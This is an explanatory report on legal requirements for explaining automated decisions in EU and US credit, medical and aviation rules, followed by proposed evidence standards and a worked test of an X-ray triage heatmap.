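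The main European right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a computer makes a decision without human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can ask whoever controls the data for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right usually doesn't cover a model that advises a doctor, as long as the doctor really makes the decision.

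In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

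"Equal weighting" could correctly describe a formula without explaining an applicant's result. Suppose a score adds up four factors worth up to 25 points each, and applicants need 60. Someone who lost points for their address would get the same description as someone who lost them for their age.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and an expert appointed by the second court said the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

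The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. For a credit profile, the national court could accept information about how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

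The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, but the Court of Justice didn't say how to check that they are. The Austrian court had asked whether people must receive enough information to verify the explanation, and had warned that companies could otherwise supply false information. The Court of Justice answered by describing what an explanation must contain, and didn't adopt the expert's list.

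If a company objects to disclosure because it claims trade secrets or wants to protect other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment therefore rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The authority has to balance the two sides' interests, which doesn't necessarily involve testing whether the explanation is true.

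### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including most models that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to ensure that organisations using their systems, such as hospitals and lenders, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also state in the instructions how accurate the system's predictions are. They must provide information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable", and the Act sets no standard for how faithful that information must be.

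Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that human supervisors can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Interpretation tools are one way to support this. The experiments with clinicians suggest that a heatmap won't be enough, since heatmaps did little to stop people from following bad advice.

Under *Article 86*, someone who suffers a seriously harmful decision has the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this applies even when a person made the final decision. It covers the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit, recruitment and public benefits. A model that reads X-rays usually isn't on that list and counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so patients generally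 can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of its output.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone Articles 13 and 14, partly because technical standards for developers were late. These articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date under the amended *Article 113*.

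However, it is unclear what anyone can do with Article 86 before December 2027, because the right applies only to high-risk systems and the European Union has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could argue that this exempts its existing credit model from Article 86 too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

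### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, they must tell applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, because lenders can't leave out a principal reason and must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

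It requires very little detail, though. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant has lived there for too short a time. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a credit score. Both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The table shows both methods for an invented applicant who scored 75 points against a pass mark of 100.

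| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 48 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 39 | 14 | 30 | 5 |

The first method ranks existing debt as the main reason, while the second ranks payment history first and existing debt last. If the lender gave only the top two reasons, the two methods would lead to different letters, and either would be acceptable under the commentary.

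These methods are closely related to SHAP. For a scoring system that adds up separate points for each factor, the interventional Shapley value is the shortfall with its sign reversed. The commentary's two methods differ only in their baseline, so a lender that applies SHAP to such a system with either baseline is doing what the commentary describes.

A model made of many decision trees usually has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of one factor, such as income, may depend on another, such as debt. Neither method can then be applied as written. The commentary allows any other method that gives "substantially similar" results, but for such a model the two methods give no results to compare with.

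The CFPB had tried to fill this gap. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that basing credit decisions on complex algorithms didn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders who picked the nearest reason from a sample form. According to the CFPB's announcement, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably have to give details of that spending, and "purchasing history" would be too general.

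The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 67 documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in court (NCLC, 2025). The Act, Regulation B and the commentary still apply, so lenders have the same basic duty as before, but less official advice on how to fulfil it with a complex model.

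### Banks' checks on their own models

Bank supervisors are more concerned with losses from bad models than with what applicants are told. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends that qualified and sufficiently independent people examine a model critically and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Explanations come up in the section on whether a model's design is sound. For some models, validators may need to evaluate the underlying theory, while for others "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

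The guidance allows a bank to use SHAP to check a credit model but doesn't require it, and doesn't discuss how to check SHAP itself. Comparing the model's predictions with later events can show that it predicted defaults correctly, but a correct prediction can come with a false explanation.

The Federal Reserve also says that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information on how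 banks use AI, so more guidance may follow.

### Medical software

An explanation can determine whether medical software counts as a medical device in the United States. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on a law that exempts some software for clinicians from device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't get this exemption, so a chest X-ray model is a device with or without a heatmap.

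According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, its intended patients, the data it needs and, in plain language, how its developers built and validated the algorithm. This information helps a doctor decide whether the software suits a type of patient. To review a particular recommendation, the doctor would also need to see the medical reasons for it. The condition resembles Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation should let people verify an answer, so it doesn't require faithfulness.

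The FDA considers that clinicians may be unable to review a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026), but it hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA's main guidance is a draft from January 2025. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers for evidence of performance, plans for managing risk, and clear labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices*. Evidence that a device diagnoses accurately would not show whether its heatmaps are faithful. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was one of the agency's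 top priorities for the next twelve months.

### Aviation and technical standards

Most of the AI Act's duties don't apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety law. But EU law now requires the European Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, when it makes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out more specific objectives in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It distinguishes explanations for people using a system in flight from those for developers and accident investigators. A pilot may have seconds to understand a warning, while an investigator can study recorded data for months. EASA therefore wants manufacturers to decide which outputs need explaining, and to make each explanation valid, clear, timely and suitably detailed. The paper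 doesn't give a minimum score for validity.

The US standards agency NIST makes the same demand in more general terms. Under its four voluntary principles, published in 2021, a system should supply explanations, users should be able to understand them, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. NIST calls the third principle "explanation accuracy" and separates it from the accuracy of the decision. It noted that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy.

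ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes methods for meeting different people's needs for explanations. It can help a developer choose a method, but it doesn't set a score that the resulting explanation must reach.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What the explanation must be | Who checks it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
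| GDPR | Data controller to the person affected | True to the procedure actually applied | Authority or court, mainly in disputes | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer to the organisation using the system | Enough to interpret the output | Assessment of the whole system, often by the developer | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected | Clear and meaningful | No specific test | Applies, with uncertain scope |
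| US credit law | Lender to applicant | True to the factors actually scored | Regulators and courts, with no set test | In force |
| US bank guidance | Bank's developers to its validators | Interpretability measures are optional | The bank | In effect but not enforceable |
| FDA, decision support | Developer to clinician | Enough for independent review | Mainly the clinician | Final guidance |
| FDA, AI devices | Manufacturer to users and the FDA | Clear about functions and limits | FDA reviews the device | Draft guidance |
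| EASA concept paper | Manufacturer to crews, developers and investigators | Valid, clear and timely | EASA, when certifying a product | Guidance |
| NIST principles | Developer to users | True to the system's process | No one is assigned | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Developer to various users | Suited to their needs | No one is assigned | Voluntary |

The rules that give people a right to reasons for a decision require accuracy most clearly, but these people usually have no access to the model, so they can't check the reasons they receive. Bank validators and device manufacturers could run the necessary tests, but no rule in the table sets a threshold that explanations must meet.

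Regulators have a reasonable excuse for not requiring a minimum faithfulness score, because faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A law that required a score of 0.8 on one metric might favour the wrong method. But this doesn't explain why the rules neglect reliability, which is easier to measure. A regulator could at least ask a lender to run the same explanation twice and report whether the reasons changed.

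### Can post hoc explanations satisfy the law?

Sceptics of post hoc explanations can point to the wording of the rules. European law covers the procedure "actually applied", and American law covers the factors "actually considered or scored". A post hoc explanation is usually an approximation, so it may name a factor the model didn't use. A footnote in the withdrawn 2022 circular warned that lenders who use post hoc methods must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

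In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues, one of them a legal scholar, argued more broadly that post hoc methods can't achieve the law's aims when the two sides have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant do. They pointed out that the lender chooses the model, the explanation method and the baseline. Several choices may be defensible but give different reasons for the refusal, so the lender can make the most convenient choice and nobody can prove it wrong.

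In a 2026 example from Hwang and colleagues, two SHAP runs on the same refusal produced top-three lists with no reason in common. American law forbids leaving out a principal reason. If the refusal had a principal reason, at least one list omitted it, and a letter based on that list would have broken the rule. The law therefore requires some reliability, although it never uses the word.

Shanklin and colleagues showed that the factor that best supports a prediction by itself may not be the factor whose removal changes the prediction most. Either could be called the "principal reason", and the American commentary doesn't specify which. Intelligibility can also conflict with accuracy. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the version of SHAP that analysts found clearest relied more on impossible combinations of features. A lender trying to give a "concise and intelligible" explanation might well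 choose that version.

Defenders of post hoc explanations can reply that the law doesn't require disclosure of the whole model. The Court of Justice held that sending someone a complex formula isn't enough, so every acceptable explanation will leave something out. A readable model doesn't guarantee compliance either. An additive model with 4,000 terms can be inspected in full, but sending all of them to a refused applicant would fail the Court's test. The Court gave as one example telling people how different data would have changed the result, and a lender can do this with any model by changing the data and running it again.

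The law doesn't ban post hoc explanations as a class, but some methods meet its requirements much more easily than others. A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the model is a true statement about that model, so it has a good chance of satisfying the GDPR. A list of SHAP scores is harder to defend under the GDPR, because the scores may not show what would have changed the decision. In the United States, the same list may be lawful even if none of its reasons would help the applicant get a loan, since the lender only has to name the principal factors. For a simple scorecard, the list can match the official method exactly, but for a complex model, the lender would need separate evidence that the listed factors were the principal ones.

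The applicant can't produce that evidence without access to the model, but the GDPR lets European data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. They could have a lender rerun its model with the applicant's data changed and compare the result with the explanation the lender sent, but the GDPR doesn't require them to do this.

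## What evidence should exist before an explanation is relied on?

Regulators have set no minimum standard for explanations, so developers, hospitals and lenders have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. Researchers have published several proposals that could help. Some deal with whether an explanation accurately describes the model and others with whether people can use it, so a hospital or lender would need to combine them.

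### Validity as an argument

A test may measure arithmetic well but be a poor way to choose nurses. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, therefore argued that we should judge the validity of a particular use of a score, not the validity of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this idea to machine learning benchmarks, which are standard datasets for comparing models. They summarise the reasoning as

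$$M\wedge A\rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $A$ is a set of assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw. Researchers state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions that would make it follow, and gather evidence for and against each one. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, since one weak span can bring it down even if the others are sound.

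Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt the collection by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, although their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore use ImageNet results to infer how models rank, rather than their error rates on photographs in general.

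Explanations can go through the same procedure. A hospital that gives radiologists a heatmap assumes that the heatmap matches what the model used, that radiologists will interpret it correctly, and that this will improve their decisions. Evidence for one of these assumptions doesn't support the others. For example, a heatmap that exactly matches what the model used may still mislead radiologists if they think the highlighted area is where the disease is.

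### Combining the proposals into a sequence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has the most detailed proposal for checking an explanation against the model. It recommends that researchers state what they are explaining, report how often the explanation is wrong, and check whether rival explanations fit equally well. It also recommends that they report the uncertainty, compare the result with null models, and describe the scope of the claim. The paper excludes studies of what people understand, so a hospital needs other guidance for those.

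*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the FDA, proposes testing the explanations produced by medical devices for consistency, plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness, in that order. Usefulness is tested in a study with clinicians, which includes only explanations that have passed the first three tests.

Lago and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap highlighting patient information in the background of an image might correctly describe a flawed model. Their procedure would reject this heatmap as implausible before testing its faithfulness. It would be better to test faithfulness first and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model.

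Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, present a 14-item checklist for studies of explanations in clinical software. They argue that widely used reporting guidelines for medical AI, such as TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, don't fully cover how to evaluate explanations or use them in practice. Researchers using the checklist report an explanation's purpose, correctness, confidence, consistency and limitations, and clinicians rate how relevant, coherent and actionable it is. However, the correctness measures it suggests for images are based on overlap with a known correct region, which is closer to measuring plausibility. None of the items calls for a null model, or for a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation.

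Together, these proposals suggest six steps:

1. State the claim, its target and its intended use (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Freiesleben and Zezulka).
2. Check that the evidence can single out one answer (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*).
3. Compare the explanation with null models (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*).
4. Report the uncertainty (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Brankovic and colleagues).
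5. Test the explanation with its intended users (Lago and colleagues).
6. Monitor it after release (Wang and Baiocchi, whose work on repeated use shows why a single trial isn't enough).

### Different uses need different evidence

Not every use requires every step. Lee and colleagues match each of their three scientific standards to a task. Fixing a known fault requires claims that a test could refute, detecting a hidden fault requires claims that hold up when someone repeats the analysis, and anticipating failures requires claims that predict behaviour in new conditions. The table extends this approach to the main uses of explanations.

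| Use | What the explanation has to do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Suggest where a fault might be | A test that could refute the suggestion, such as changing the suspected feature and rerunning the model, and a new test after the repair |
| Supporting a clinician | Improve decisions beyond what the prediction does | Null models, repeated runs, and a randomised comparison with the prediction alone that includes cases the model gets wrong |
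| Giving reasons to an applicant | Name factors that really led to the decision | Reruns with those factors changed, the same reasons under other defensible settings, and a check that applicants understand them |
| Certifying safety | Show that the model lacks a particular fault | Proof that the method finds such faults when they are present, independent repetition, and direct tests of the model's behaviour |

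Explanations need the least evidence when they are used for debugging and the most when they are used to certify safety, because an explanation method that finds no faults may have missed some. Developers can measure how often a method misses faults by planting known ones in copies of the model. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than one such fault in ten, they would have to plant 29 and the method would have to find them all, since $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$. Even then, the result would apply only to faults similar to the planted ones.

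### Testing a heatmap on an X-ray triage tool

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that moves suspected cases of collapsed lung to the front of the radiologists' queue and adds a heatmap to each X-ray it flags. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many of the positive training images may show patients who already have a tube. A model that learned to recognise tubes would look accurate but miss untreated patients, who need attention most urgently.

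The developer first has to state a claim specific enough to test. "The heatmap shows what the model is looking at" is too vague. A better claim is that blurring a region the heatmap scores higher will lower the model's estimate more than blurring a lower-scored region of the same size. The developer should also state which patients and X-ray machines the claim covers. If the heatmap ranks the two regions correctly in 88% of pairs, it is wrong in 12%, compared with 50% for guessing.

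This is a claim about the model, and radiologists may want something else. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study with 112 clinicians and developers. The developers prioritized understanding the model, while the clinicians cared more about whether an explanation was clinically plausible. If the hospital wants the heatmap to show where the lung has collapsed, the developer also has to compare it with radiologists' outlines.

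Next, the developer has to check whether the evidence can distinguish a model that uses the lung from one that uses the tube. On an X-ray 1,120 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 heatmap covers a square of 80 by 80 pixels, which could easily contain both the tube and the edge of the lung. The developer therefore needs X-rays that show a collapsed lung without a tube and others that show a tube without a collapsed lung. Leaving out these cases won't help because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, asking fewer questions can never rule out an explanation that already fits perfectly. If no suitable images exist, the developer should report that the model may be using either the lung or the tube.

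Using random networks as null models can show whether a heatmap depends on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only one block of layers, or using a partly trained copy of the model, because each comparison answers a different question. Klein and colleagues propose comparing an explanation with a random one. For X-rays, comparing it with another patient's heatmap would be a more demanding test, because most chests look alike. If the other patient's heatmap picks the right region in 80% of pairs, a score of 88% for the patient's own heatmap is much less impressive than it looked next to the 50% expected from a random explanation.

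To measure uncertainty, Brankovic and colleagues recommend recalculating explanations on random samples of the data, or training several versions of the model from different starting values. Resampling is faster, but mostly captures variation in the data. The developer should also vary the X-rays. When Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, the heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the image's rotation, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. One example was rotated by 50 degrees, much more than most patients would move, so the developer should choose variations that occur in the clinic.

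### How many clinicians a trial needs

If the heatmap passes these tests, researchers can randomly assign radiologists to see either the tool's flag alone or the flag with the heatmap. Suppose radiologists judge 80% of cases correctly with the flag alone, and the hospital would consider a rise to 85% worthwhile. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

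where $p_1=0.80$ and $p_2=0.85$. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The result is about 900 decisions.

But decisions by the same radiologist aren't independent, because some radiologists are better than others. If these differences account for 5% of the variation (an intraclass correlation of 0.05) and each radiologist reads 20 X-rays, the researchers have to multiply the 900 decisions by $1+(20-1)\times0.05=1.95$, which gives about 1,760 decisions, or 88 radiologists, in each group. Most existing studies of clinicians are much smaller. A trial would need about 295 radiologists in each group to detect a gain of 2.8 points, like the one in the 2025 skin cancer study.

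The study would need about 86 radiologists in total, instead of 176, if each one read ten X-rays with the heatmap and ten without, because differences between radiologists would largely cancel out. However, seeing some heatmaps might change how they read the other X-rays. Both calculations assume that the radiologists read different X-rays. If everyone reads the same 20, the result may depend on which 20 the researchers chose.

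The trial should include enough of the tool's mistakes to show whether the heatmap helps radiologists notice them. If the tool is right 90% of the time, it will make about two mistakes in 20 X-rays, so 88 radiologists each reading 20 X-rays would make only about 176 decisions on wrong advice. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of mistakes radiologists accept, the trial would need about 400 such decisions in each group. Researchers could include six mistakes in every 20 X-rays, but they would then have to weight the results to match the tool's real error rate.

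Suppose the heatmap beats the null models and gives stable results, but it doesn't make radiologists more accurate. The hospital should then narrow its conclusion, as with ImageNet. Engineers could keep using the heatmap to look for shortcuts, but the hospital would have no good reason to show it to radiologists.

### Monitoring after release

A heatmap that passed every test may become misleading when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or the developer retrains the model. Regulators are still working out how to monitor such changes. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the FDA asked for public comments on how to monitor AI devices and ensure that their outputs are explainable. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes a workshop the agency held in February 2026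 on monitoring and on predetermined plans for changing a model. Such a plan should cover the explanations too, because evidence about the old model's heatmaps may not apply to the new model's.

The hospital can repeat some of the tests routinely, for example by checking one pair of regions on each of 200 X-rays every month. If the heatmap still picks the right region 88% of the time, the monthly result will have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The hospital could investigate whenever the figure falls below 83%, which would happen by chance about once every five or six years.

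Monitoring the effect on radiologists is harder because they all have the heatmap once the hospital adopts it. The hospital could randomly choose a few to continue without it. Wang and Baiocchi note that a tool can run silently on those radiologists' cases and record the advice it would have given, so researchers can compare the two groups on the same kinds of advice. They also recommend looking at the immediate and habituation effects together. If the heatmap improves decisions at first but the benefit fades, radiologists may have stopped looking at it, and a better display or workflow might help. If it never improved decisions, the hospital would do better to remove it.

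### Is this much testing worth the cost?

The tests on the model take fairly little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that testing a post hoc method requires no retraining, and that several null models take no more computation than running the network once. The trial takes more effort. At three minutes per decision, 176 radiologists reading 20 X-rays each would take 176 hours, about a month of one person's working time. That is a modest amount of time for a tool that may affect thousands of patients, although recruiting so many radiologists could be difficult.

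*Evaluating Explainability* (2026), the published version of the FDA researchers' paper, cites the burden on manufacturers and regulators as a reason to limit human evaluation. Running the cheap tests first reduces that burden, because many explanations will fail them and never need a trial. A manufacturer can also run one trial for a tool it sells to many hospitals, while each hospital repeats the cheap tests on its own X-rays.

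### Can standards become box-ticking?

Developers may learn to satisfy a checklist without producing better explanations. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction, clinicians compared a model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers looked for support in the medical literature. The researchers concluded that the patterns reflected "mechanistic clinical relationships rather than coincidental correlations" and counted this as meeting the CLIX-M checklist's plausibility requirement. But clinicians can find a coincidental correlation plausible, and Brankovic and colleagues themselves warn that popular methods such as SHAP and LIME don't establish causes.

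Readers can also mistake a complete checklist for a good result. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which presents a system for reasoning about rare diseases, marks CLIX-M items as "fully addressed" and lists where it covers them. The list helps readers find the evidence, but an explanation can perform badly on an item that the researchers have fully reported.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper on evaluating AI agents, Caban (2026) criticises researchers for borrowing cut-offs for agreement between raters from behavioural science. Caban proposes minimum values that rise with the consequences, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for scores that determine whether a system can go into use. Thresholds for explanations should also rise with the consequences, but copying Caban's numbers would again borrow cut-offs from another field. Lago and colleagues set no thresholds and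 expect developers to justify one for each application.

The best basis for choosing a test's pass threshold is the harm that a wrong explanation would do. For example, a lender might decide that no more than one applicant in 100 should get a different main reason when the explanation method is run again on the same application, and then use enough random draws to meet that limit. The lender should set the threshold before seeing the results, and someone other than the developer should run the test.

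### Is it too early for standards?

*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* says that no validated instrument measures both an explanation's technical accuracy and its clinical relevance. Brankovic and colleagues call their checklist provisional and plan to refine it with a wider panel of experts. Standards that require a single metric could therefore favour the wrong methods for years.

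This is a good argument against a compulsory metric, but not against requiring evidence. A developer can state a claim, try to refute it and report the uncertainty using any method, including methods not yet invented. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research, which generates ideas for later testing, but that exemption doesn't cover a hospital that is about to use an explanation in patient care.

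### Deploying a model without an explanation

A hospital could also use the triage tool without the heatmap. If a trial finds that heatmaps don't improve decisions, radiologists lose little by not seeing them and may save time. An untested heatmap could lead radiologists to trust wrong advice. The sensible default is therefore to leave an explanation out until there is evidence that it helps.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in guidance on how to act on a model's output. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that a note such as "often misses small collapses in patients lying down" might help radiologists more than a heatmap.

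A developer who leaves out the explanation still has to test whether the model relies on shortcuts such as chest tubes. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not official policy, cites a British and American standard for cases where a system can't be fully explainable. Under that standard, manufacturers should justify the lack of an explanation and take steps to reduce the resulting risks. For the triage tool, these steps could include having a radiologist read every X-ray within a fixed time, whether or not the tool flags it.

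A lender that has to give reasons for refusals doesn't have this option. If its explanations fail the tests, it has to find better ones, such as counterfactuals checked by rerunning the model, or switch to a model whose decisions it can explain.
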